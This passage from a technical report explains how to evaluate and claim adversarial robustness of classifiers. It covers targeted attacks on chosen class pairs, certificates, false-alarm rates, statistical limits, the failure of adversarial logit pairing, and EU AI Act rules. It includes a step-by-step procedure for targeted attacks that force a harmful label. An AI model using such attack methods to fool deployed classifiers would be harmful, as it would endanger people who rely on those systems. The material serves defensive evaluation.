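| α,β-CROWN, for one budget | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The certificate is also certain, unlike one from smoothing.

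The Malimg result says little about detecting malware, however, because both classes in the main test are malware. Licences generally prevent researchers from sharing harmless commercial programs, so Pfrommer and colleagues distinguished one common family, Allaple.A, from a mixture of 24 others and certified the mixture. They call the byte guarantee mainly illustrative and unlikely to have an immediate practical impact, since reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing what the program does. Inserting one byte near the start of a file would also shift every byte after it.

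A classifier with more than two classes can use the same method if only one class needs protection. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest using a feature-convex detector to separate the sensitive class from everything else, then an ordinary classifier to sort the rest. For traffic signs, the detector would detect stop signs, and its radius would cover misclassifying a stop sign as any other sign.

### A detector that flags everything

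A detector that flags every input is perfectly robust but useless, like a sign classifier that always answers "stop". It is monotone and convex, and its certified radius is infinite. A score for robustness against missed malware therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.

The two are linked by the threshold. Suppose the detector flags an input when g(φ(x)) + τ is above zero, where τ is a number the developer chooses. Raising τ by 1 adds 1 / (L × ‖∇g‖*) to every radius, which is 20 in the example above, but it also flags more harmless inputs. The following made-up detector has a constant of 1 and a dual norm of 0.05 for every file. It gives five malicious files scores of −0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2, and five harmless files scores of −3.3, −2.3, −1.6, −0.6 and 0.4:

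| τ | Malware caught | Malware with a radius of at least 20 | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A developer could report a certified share anywhere from 40% to 100% for this detector just by choosing τ.

Pfrommer and colleagues propose plotting the certified share for every radius and threshold, which gives a surface instead of a curve. At a radius of zero, the surface shows the share of malware caught without an attack. They label the threshold axis with the difference in accuracy between the two classes, so a reader can see how much accuracy on harmless inputs is lost to reach each certified share. The surface is easy to compute for their networks because τ doesn't change the gradient. For most other methods it would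 take far too long, so they compare methods at the threshold where both classes have the same accuracy.

That is a fair way to compare methods, but a poor setting for a real detector. If both accuracies were 95%, the detector would flag one in 20 harmless files.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high if nearly all inputs are harmless. If a share p of all files is malware, and the detector catches a share d of the malware and flags a share f of the harmless files, the share of alarms that are genuine is

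p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

About half the files in Incer and colleagues' tests over time were malware. Applying the average rates of their two detectors to other mixtures gives:

| Share of malware | Genuine alarms, monotone | Genuine alarms, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 87% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 8% |

At the rate in the bottom row, 1,000 of every million files would be malicious. The monotone detector would catch 619 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms. For half its alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06%. But stricter thresholds catch less malware. One of Incer and colleagues' monotone detectors had a false-alarm rate of 0.24% and caught only 37% of the malware.

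The false-alarm rate can also change after the developer sets the threshold. A monotone detector trained on scans from before late March 2013 had a false-alarm rate of 1.0% on the next scans, but 9.1% on scans from February 2014. The ordinary detector got worse by about as much. Training against attacks can also raise the rate. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier work in which retraining a detector on attacked files drastically increased its false alarms.

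The same arithmetic applies when an AI developer uses a classifier to screen requests for dangerous help. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier misses 5% of those and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 50 flagged requests would be dangerous, even though both error rates sound low.

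An average over several domains can hide a weak one, just as overall robust error can hide a weak pair of classes. If a classifier misses 1% of 900 dangerous requests about biology and 30% of 100 about hacking, its overall miss rate is 3.9%. A reader needs both rates for each domain, and the number and type of requests in each test.

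## Testing a claim about one pair of classes

Suppose a car maker claims that attackers can make its classifier mistake very few stop signs for speed limit signs. Most standard tests can't confirm this, because they look for any wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to state the attacker's goal, including which errors count, before they test a defence. To support a claim about one pair of classes, the tester needs an attack that targets that pair and enough inputs to rule out chance.

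### What an untargeted attack leaves out

Take a made-up stop sign and an attacker who can change one number in its image by up to 1 in either direction. If δ is the change, the score for "stop" leads the score for "yield" by 0.4 − δ and the score for "speed limit" by 0.8 + δ:

| Change (δ) | Lead over yield | Lead over speed limit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | −0.2 | Speed limit |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Stop |
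| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.3 | Yield |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.8 | Yield |

The attacker can produce either wrong label. An untargeted attack that starts from the unaltered image tries to reduce the smaller lead, so it raises δ and stops just past 0.4, where the label becomes "yield". With 100 signs like this one, the tester's confusion table would show 100 stop signs read as yield and none as a speed limit, even though the true pairwise robust error is 100% for both targets.

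An untargeted attack can also miss the harmful error without finding any other. Suppose the lead over yield is 0.4 − 0.3δ instead. It never drops below 0.1, so the attacker can't make the classifier output "yield". The attack still starts by reducing the smaller lead, ends at δ = 1 and fails. The tester then counts the sign as robust, although any δ below −0.8 makes the classifier label it a speed limit.

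Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Starting the attack from a random point helps, but in their example only half the starting points lead to the error, so two starts find it 75% of the time. They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When the attacker could reach only one of the two wrong classes, an untargeted attack with two starts succeeded 92.4% of the time, while attacking each wrong class in turn always succeeded. With more classes, the untargeted attack did worse as the number of reachable classes fell, so it was least reliable on the better classifiers.

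Gowal and colleagues prove that their method always works on linear models if the set of allowed changes is convex. They have no such proof for deep networks, and they can construct networks on which the untargeted attack does better.

On real networks the difference can be several percentage points. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 61.1% under an untargeted attack and 56.3% when the attack targeted each wrong class. The untargeted attack had 20 random starts, and giving it 1,000 starts with half as many steps each made it slightly weaker.

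In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared targeted and untargeted versions of one attack. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 tests on photographs, and in one of them it lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. Part of its advantage may come from running nine times per image, while the untargeted version ran five times. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version was stronger against six of nine networks.

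On ImageNet, as in Ma and colleagues' tests, an untargeted attack mostly finds confusions between similar things. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on others. When an altered dog photograph fooled another network, the new label was another kind of dog about 85% of the time. Across all classes, 71% of the successful images got a label that had been among the network's top five for the original photograph. A harmful target that looks nothing like the seed class would rarely appear in such results, even if an attacker could reach it.

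### Attacking each harmful target

A test for a set of harmful targets can go as follows:

1. Choose the seed class and list the harmful targets before looking at any results.
2. For each seed image and each harmful target t, search within the budget for the altered image x′ with the highest value of f_t(x′) − (highest score of any other class). Repeat from several random starting points.
3. Count a success only if the label is t.
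4. Count the image as failed if any attempt on any harmful target succeeds.
5. Keep a record of every target reached for each image.

The formula in the second step differs from those of Gowal and colleagues and of Croce and Hein. Their formulas raise the target class's score above the true class's, which is enough to show that the classifier no longer predicts the true class. But a third class may then have the highest score, so the attack can end on a harmless label even though it could have produced the harmful one.

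The fourth step combines the attacks' results image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on 10% of the images and another succeeds on a different 10%. The combined error is 20%, but reporting either attack alone would give 10%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count whenever a test uses several attacks.

The record in the fifth step supplies the pairwise table and both kinds of cost from the section on metrics. It takes longer to produce because the tester can't move on to the next image after the first success. If only one target class is harmful, though, the test needs only one targeted search per image and starting point.

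AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks from Croce and Hein, stops early. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that it runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. This is efficient for measuring overall robust error, but it yields at most one wrong label per image. Its targeted attacks also try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which covers every target on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% on ImageNet. A developer worried about a target outside those nine has to add it by hand.

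### The case of adversarial logit pairing

A defence for ImageNet classifiers seemed to be a large advance but failed a stronger test within months. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty to adversarial training that grows with the difference between a network's scores for an image and for the attacked version. It reported 27.9% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier result and 3.9% for its own adversarial training without the penalty.

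They measured this using only targeted attacks, aimed at either a random class or the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They followed published advice that untargeted attacks on ImageNet reveal little, because they mostly make the network mistake one class for a similar one, such as one breed of dog for another.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 was enough to lower its accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of the attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps:

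| Who ran the attack | Target | Steps, at most | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Random or least likely class | 10 | 27.9% | Not reported |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Random class | 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Any wrong class | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the middle row, accuracy and attack success add up to 99.2%. The other 0.8% of images got a wrong label that was not the target. A claim about one pair of classes should use the success rate, because those images also lower accuracy under a targeted attack.

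The collapse probably happened mainly because the first attack was too weak. Both groups aimed at random classes, so the choice of target can't explain the drop from 27.9% to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues' longest attack had 10 steps of up to 2/255 each, barely enough to cross the budget of 16/255 once. Engstrom and colleagues found that attacks needed more steps to succeed on the defended network than on an ordinary one, although the defended network was no more robust in the end.

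The choice of target would have been a problem even if the attack had been strong. Engstrom and colleagues point out that robustness to random targets is a weaker property than robustness to any error. Carlini and Wagner's tests showed that an attacker can reach the easiest target with a much smaller change than a random target requires. Here the difference in accuracy was only half a point, because the network already had almost no robustness.

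Randomly chosen target classes don't support a claim about one pair either. With one random target for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, at least 949,000 of the 999,000 ordered pairs of classes would go untested.

It is not entirely clear what Engstrom and colleagues refuted. The paper's results came from InceptionV3 networks, while the released network was a ResNet. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but said they had used different, unreleased networks for the paper. The 0.6% therefore applies to the released network, and outside researchers could not check the paper's 27.9%.

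Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a second released network, for Tiny-ImageNet, and found that it too seemed robust only because the attack was weak. Its accuracy under random-target attacks was 31.8% with 10 steps, 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when 100 random starts were added. They also trained networks on half attacked and half unaltered images, as Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended. Adding the penalty to this training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When they trained on attacked images only, the penalty raised it from 16.3% to 16.5%. The penalty may help a little, but Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether even the larger gains were real or arose because the attack was still too weak.

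### Checking the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and reporting which type produced each result. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the true class, while targeted attacks raise the score of a chosen wrong class, so each may succeed where the other fails. An untargeted attack can also help test a claim about one pair of classes if the tester counts only the images that the classifier assigns to the harmful class.

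Several of their other checks also work for a single pair. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. A larger budget should never lower the success rate. If a targeted attack fails even with no limit on the change, the attack is faulty, since the attacker could replace the whole stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign.

A tester should also try an attack that doesn't use gradients, because some defences make the gradients useless without making the classifier robust. AutoAttack includes one, and it gives a warning if that attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the others have finished. Croce and colleagues describe a network that set off this warning. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 18.5%, but running the gradient-free attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. For a claim about one pair,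 the gradient-free attack, like the others, has to aim at the harmful target.

Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release the exact network they tested, which would have settled the doubt about logit pairing.

### How many images a claim needs

Even with a perfect attack, a tester learns only about the images in the test. The proofs in earlier sections also cover only particular images, so they don't guarantee anything about new ones.

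Suppose an attacker can push a share p of all stop signs into "speed limit". If the test images are a random sample, the chance of seeing no failures among n of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest p for which this chance is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After a test with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the pairwise robust error against this attack is at most p, which is 0.3% for 1,000 images and 5.8% for 50. To claim an error below 0.1%, the tester would need to test about 3,000 stop signs with no failures. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, too few to support that claim.

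RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 random images, about five per class. If a network fails on none of the five, its true error rate on that class could still be as high as 45%. Having so few images per class doesn't matter for an overall average, but it rules out nearly any claim about a single class.

If some attacks succeed, the limit rises further. In Zhang and Evans's 4 → 9 result, 10 of 982 images lacked a proof, so the 95% upper limit is about 1.7%.

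These limits assume that the images are independent. The German traffic-sign benchmark keeps 30 images of each physical sign, so 1,000 images could come from about 33 signs. If images of the same sign tend to fail or survive together, the test is closer to one with 33 images, for which the limit is about 9%. The limits also assume that the images resemble those the classifier will receive in use.

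A large sample doesn't make up for a weak attack. If Kannan and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images, their 27.9% figure had a sampling error of only about 0.4 points either way.

### Many pairs at once

The 0.3% limit holds for a pair that the tester chose in advance. Suppose instead that someone fills in all 90 cells of a CIFAR-10 table and then looks for cells with no failures. If the true error rate were 0.3% in every cell, four or five cells would still show no failures in 1,000 images by chance. A developer who picked one of those cells and quoted the limit for a single test would overstate the evidence.

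The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk of error by the number of claims. With 90 pairs, each one gets a risk of 0.056%, and the limit for a pair with no failures becomes

p = 1 − (0.05/90)^(1/n)

| Images per seed class | One pair chosen in advance | All 90 pairs together |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% |

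The correction remains valid when several pairs share the same images, as they do here. Making 90 claims instead of one multiplies the limit by only about 2.5.

Grouping the targets can reduce the correction further. If a stop sign counts as a failure when it is classified as any of three harmful targets, the test has only one failure rate. With no failures in 1,000 images, the upper limit on that rate is 0.3%, and the same limit applies to each of the three pairwise error rates. Similarly, a tester who found no failures of any kind in CIFAR-10 would need to correct for only ten seed classes, which gives a limit of 0.53% for every pair.

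Shah and colleagues apply the same correction to their class scores, which run from 0 to about 1.25. With K classes, n images in each and a permitted risk of δ, every measured score is within

√(π × ln(2K/δ) / (4n))

of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For ten classes of 1,000 images and a risk of 5%, this is 0.069. For 1,000 classes of 50 images, as in ImageNet's validation set, it is 0.41, or about a third of the whole scale. Nearly all of the increase comes from having fewer images per class. Shah and colleagues also give a bound of about 0.35 for the range between the highest and lowest class scores with 50 images per class. Their own formula for the range doubles the margin, which gives 0.82.

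Even the margin of 0.069 is too wide for some of their CIFAR-10 comparisons. One network scores 0.047 for dogs and 0.062 for cats, so the bound can't show which class is weaker. But the formula allows for the most spread-out scores possible, so the real sampling errors are probably smaller.

### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

A class can have the highest measured error because it is hard, because its test images happened to be difficult, or both. Picking the highest of many measurements favours classes whose test images happened to be difficult, so the measured worst-class robust error tends to be higher than the true one.

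Suppose an attacker can fool a classifier on images from every class at the same underlying rate of 50%, so no class is weaker than any other. In a test set with ten classes of 1,000 images each, the worst class will still have a measured error of about 52.4% on average, because of sampling variation. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, that figure rises to about 72%.

The same effect makes some very low scores hard to interpret. If the true robust accuracy were 6% in each of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, the classifier would still get all 50 test images wrong under attack in about nine of them. A worst-class accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't show that any class has a true robust accuracy of zero. The same is true of Shah and colleagues' near-zero worst-class scores on ImageNet.

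This bias can also make a network seem to improve when it hasn't. If a developer finds the worst class on one set of images, retrains the network and then tests that class on new images, the measured error for that class will tend to fall even if the retraining did nothing. Testing the old network on the new images as well would reveal this.

One way to remove the bias is to split the test images, using half to find the worst class and the other half to measure its error. Bad luck in the first half has no effect on the second. However, the sampling error is about 1.4 times as large as with all the images. The chosen class may also not be the true worst one, particularly if several classes have similar error rates, so the new figure is unbiased for that class but may be too low for the worst-class robust error.

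To claim that no class has an error above some level, the tester can use all the images and calculate a Bonferroni-corrected upper limit on the error of every class. The highest limit covers the worst class, whichever it is. For example, with the spectral penalty of Jin and colleagues, one network had a robust accuracy of 34.9% in its worst CIFAR-10 class, an error of 65.1%. Correcting for ten classes of 1,000 images each gives an upper limit of about 69%.

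Small differences between methods call for similar caution. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the spectral penalty beat FAAL by 1.3 percentage points in the worst class, which is 13 images out of 1,000. To tell whether this is more than chance, we would need to know how many images each method got right that the other got wrong, and how much the results vary when training is repeated.

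## What a developer can claim from each kind of result

If no change within the budget can make the classifier mislabel an image of a stop sign, then none can make it label the image a speed limit sign. The reverse doesn't hold, since a change within the budget may still make the classifier label the image a yield sign. To show from pairwise results that an image is fully robust, a developer has to rule out every wrong class for that image at the same budget.

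### What an average implies for one pair

A low average error over a whole test set only loosely limits the error of any one class. Suppose a test set has ten classes of 100 images each, and the overall robust error is 5%. An attacker can then cause 50 images to be misclassified. All 50 could belong to the same seed class, which would have an error of 50%, and they could all be misclassified as the same target class.

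This limit can be weak in practice. Zhang and Evans could not certify 1,380 of the 10,000 test digits for the network they had trained for overall robustness. Only 982 of the test images are 4s, so the average alone doesn't rule out that all of them were open to attack. Only the pairwise figures narrow this down. For example, 99 of the 982 images lacked a proof of robustness against the error 4 → 9.

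The table gives the highest error that a single pair, from seed class j to target class k, can have under each kind of result. N is the number of inputs in the denominator of the measure, and N_j is the number from class j:

| Known result | Highest possible pairwise error |
|---|---|
| Worst-class robust error w | w |
| Overall robust error e | e × N / N_j |
| Cost-sensitive robust error s | s × N / N_j, if the pair has a cost |
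| Robust cost r | r × N / (N_j × C_jk), if the pair has a cost |

If the pair's cost is zero, the last two results set no limit on it at all.

Even when the pair has a high cost, the robust cost can be low while an attacker can cause that error often. Suppose stop signs are one of 43 equally common classes, misclassifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign costs 10, and every other error costs 1. A robust cost of 0.2 could mean either that an attacker can cause errors of cost 1 on a fifth of all images, or that they can make the classifier label 86% of stop signs as speed limit signs and cause no other error (0.2 × 43 / 10 = 0.86).

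The same problem affects a cost-sensitive robust error that covers several pairs. When Zhang and Evans counted any digit turning into a 1 as an error, their specially trained network lacked a robustness proof for 12 of 8,865 images, or 0.14%. If all 12 were 4s, the pairwise error for 4 → 1 would be 1.2%, nine times as high.

### What a complete claim states

A reader should be able to tell from a claim what evidence would refute it. For a classifier's robustness to chosen errors, the claim should state:

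- the exact network, and how often it mislabels unaltered inputs
- the seed and target classes
- the changes it covers, as a norm and a budget or as a list of edits
- the highest error rate that the evidence allows, and the confidence level
- the test data, including the number of inputs from each seed class and how the developer chose them
- whether the evidence is a proof or an attack and, for an attack, which one and how long it ran
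- the errors it leaves out, especially the same error in the reverse direction

Zhang and Evans's result for 4 → 9 supports the following claim:

> For 972 of the 982 images of a 4 in the MNIST test set, there is a proof that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot make this network label the image a 9. If these images are a random sample of the 4s the network will receive, at most 1.7% of those 4s lack such a proof, with 95% confidence. Without an attack, the network mislabels 3.00% of all test digits. The claim does not cover 4s labelled as other digits, 9s labelled as 4s, or other kinds of change.

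It would be easy to shorten this into something false. Here are three examples.

The proofs rule out only one of the nine wrong labels, so they don't support the claim that at least 98% of 4s keep their label under attack. An attacker might be able to turn most of the 4s into 1s or 7s, and the training for this task did nothing to make that harder.

Cost-sensitive training cut the number of images without a proof by 90%, from 99 to 10. This doesn't show that it cut the number of successful attacks by 90%. Attacks might succeed on only ten of the baseline's 99 images and on all ten of the new network's, in which case the training would not have reduced the number of successful attacks. To support the claim about attacks, someone would have to attack both networks with 9 as the target.

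The 1.7% result does not support the claim that "a cheque reader that uses this network will read at most 1.7% of forged 4s as 9s." A forger can close the top of a 4 with a pen stroke, which turns white pixels black and changes each of them by up to 1, five times the budget. If the forgery is good, "9" is also the correct reading of the altered digit, so robustness would not prevent that reading. Digits on scanned cheques may also differ from those in MNIST.

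### Choosing the pair or the costs after seeing the results

A claim can also mislead when every statement in it is true. A developer who measured every pair in the table for the baseline network could advertise its 0.26% error for 1 → 9 and leave out the pairs with errors of about 10%. Part of such a low figure may be luck, which a correction for multiple claims can account for. The rest is due to the pair being unusually easy, and readers might take the figure as typical of the network even if tests on more images confirmed it.

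The choice of costs offers the same opportunity. In the earlier traffic-sign example, if the dangerous error costs twice as much as an ordinary one, the robust cost is 0.233 for A and 0.247 for B. If it costs five times as much, the figures are 0.433 and 0.267. Each model's developer could therefore truthfully say that their model has the lower robust cost.

Developers can prevent this by writing down the pair, the costs, the budget, the attack and the test images before anyone measures the model, and publishing the plan or giving it to an outside tester. The results then can't influence these choices. Developers should also give their reasons for the costs, because they could still pick an easy and harmless pair in advance.

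Zhang and Evans used the baseline's results on the test images to choose their three single pairs, one with low vulnerability, one with medium and one with high. The high one was 4 → 9. Choosing it for its high measured error may have made the baseline's 10.08% slightly too high and exaggerated the improvement, but the effect is small. The sampling error of that figure is about one percentage point, and even if chance had added two points, the rate would still have fallen from about 8% to 1%. The choice is unlikely to have made the new network's 1.02% look better, because images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for another.

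They also published results for all ten seed classes and all ten target classes, so readers can check whether the examples in their main table are typical. But they give the new method's results for only three of the 90 individual seed-target pairs.

The 2026 paper *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes a method that picks a threshold using randomly noisy copies of some images. One version uses one batch of noise to pick the threshold and a fresh batch to check it. Because the threshold is fixed before the second batch is drawn, the usual confidence limits apply without a correction for the search. If the check fails, the method approves nothing. Trying again with more noise requires dividing the permitted risk of error among the attempts.

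A developer can also explore one set of images to choose a pair of classes, fix that choice, and then test the pair on new images. Retries need similar care, because a false claim with a 5% chance of passing each test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

### Does certified robustness make a system secure?

A deployed classifier receives inputs with no label showing their true class or whether someone has altered them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness therefore doesn't yet imply security.

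A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a certain distance, whether or not that label is right. If an attacker has already altered an image of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it "speed limit", the classifier may certify that label. If a smoothed classifier gave the same class 75% of the votes for every input, and the rest to one other class, then with σ = 0.5 every input would have a certified radius of 0.34, though the classifier would be useless.

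They also show how little protection a certificate may give against an attacker who uses another norm. Let d be the number of values in the input. A certified L2 radius of r covers every L1 change smaller than r, but it covers L-infinity changes only up to

r / √d

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of up to about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 steps of brightness. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers only a third of a step, so changing every pixel value by one step would exceed the guarantee. Certificates for these norms are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image.

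Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who can see them, because they mark regions where searching for adversarial examples would fail. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead owners to neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater".

They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think the way people present certificates is likely to create a false sense of security. They also reject the idea that researchers can wait to explain what certificates mean until the methods reach ordinary users.

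A stronger reply extends the earlier argument about checking a predicted label against the possible true ones. If the certified radius of an incoming image is larger than any change the attackers can make, the classifier would have given the original image the same label, although the certificate doesn't show whether anyone altered the image.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the label stays constant against an attacker with a known limit, but point out that it may still be wrong. Their argument is therefore most convincing as a criticism of how people describe certificates. The practical value of a constant label depends on whether anything holds attackers to the limit. A spammer or a person with a sticker has no reason to respect an L2 limit. A developer who advertises a certificate should at least state the limit, the reason for expecting attackers to stay within it, and the error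 rate without an attack.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses a quick proxy check in place of most of the network runs that randomized smoothing needs. Its basic version works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images like those the system will receive. The main experiments used 200 to 500.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of them. The proxy can make a mistake only on images that the certificate doesn't cover.
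3. Add noise to each image once and run the network on it. The proxy approves the image if the network's score for its label is above a threshold.
4. Set the threshold as low as possible while keeping approvals of uncertified images below a corrected limit.

The correction allows for the fact that the calibration images are unaltered while future inputs may not be. If α is the permitted share of false approvals and r is the attacker's L2 budget, the corrected limit is

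Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

With α at 5%, σ at 0.5 and a budget of 0.25, it is 1.6%. Once the threshold is set, the proxy needs only one noisy copy of each new input. These are the results for ImageNet with a budget of 0.14:

| Method | Images approved | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then the full certificate if the proxy rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

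Every row uses 50 of its runs to choose the label. The combined method approves 2.3 percentage points more images than the full certificate, and these extra images are the proxy's false approvals.

The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will both have a label that the attack changed and pass the proxy's check. The average is over inputs, random noise and possible sets of calibration images, so an unlucky calibration set can lead to a higher rate. The method gives no guarantee for a single input, whereas the full certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong about any given input.

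The guarantee doesn't cover any single class either. If stop signs are one of 43 equally common classes, it could hold even if the proxy approved every stop sign that an attacker had turned into something else. The guarantee also requires the original images to come in the same mixture as the calibration images, so it doesn't apply when an attacker submits only stop signs.

The measured rates on CIFAR-10 were much more even than this worst case. The table shows some of the classes for a budget of 0.12. It counts an approval as false if the full certificate didn't cover the image, although some of those images may be robust anyway:

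| Class | Falsely approved | Approved in total | False share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3.5% | 62.1% | 5.6% |
| Deer | 3.2% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Cat | 2.8% | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| Ship | 2.5% | 66.0% | 3.8% |
| Dog | 2.1% | 35.0% | 6.0% |
| All ten classes | 2.8% | 47.0% | 6.0% |

No class exceeded the 5% target, but four of the ten exceeded the corrected limit of 2.97%. Trucks have the highest rate of false approvals among all their images, while deer have the highest rate among approved images. Someone deciding whether to trust an approval needs the second rate, shown in the last column. About one in eight approved deer images had no certificate, which a reader could easily miss if the guarantee mentions only 5%.

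The paper suggests setting a separate threshold for each class, which takes more data. The method can't approve anything until it has at least 62 calibration images for a budget of 0.25, or 244 for a budget of 0.5, and every class would need that many labeled images. A developer who calibrates on stop signs alone would have to apply that threshold to every input, because the true class of each input is unknown.

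### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The National Law Review explains that these systems include ones used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Two of the act's articles cover what developers must measure and disclose.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, developers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. They must also take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article doesn't specify a metric, norm or budget, but it calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

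According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must give the system's accuracy, the level of robustness that the developer has tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that robustness. "When appropriate", they must also describe the system's performance for specific groups of people. Whether a skin-lesion classifier works less well for older patients, for example, is a question about a group of people, while how often it labels malignant lesions benign is a question about a class.

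Neither article requires a robustness figure for any single class or pair of classes, so their wording would allow a developer to report one overall robust error. However, Article 13 requires the instructions to mention known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer who knows that small changes to an image can make the classifier label malignant lesions as benign would probably have to disclose this, though not necessarily as a percentage.

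Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

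Under the same regulation, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, including the passage on adversarial examples, if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

The standards are meant to turn these general duties into technical requirements. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness. Work on a separate part about accuracy began in August 2026, according to another DIN entry. A draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May. The public summary of prEN 18229-2 doesn't mention class-specific figures. According to the summary, the standard isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to name particular harmful errors, but it could still require developers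 to identify and report which errors are harmful in their own systems.

Medical law comes closer to requiring separate figures for each class. The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. It requires the instructions for use to give a test's clinical performance, such as its diagnostic sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. For a classifier with two classes, these are the accuracy rates of the two seed classes. But they describe ordinary samples, not samples or data that someone has altered to cause an error, so the regulation doesn't require class-specific robustness figures either.
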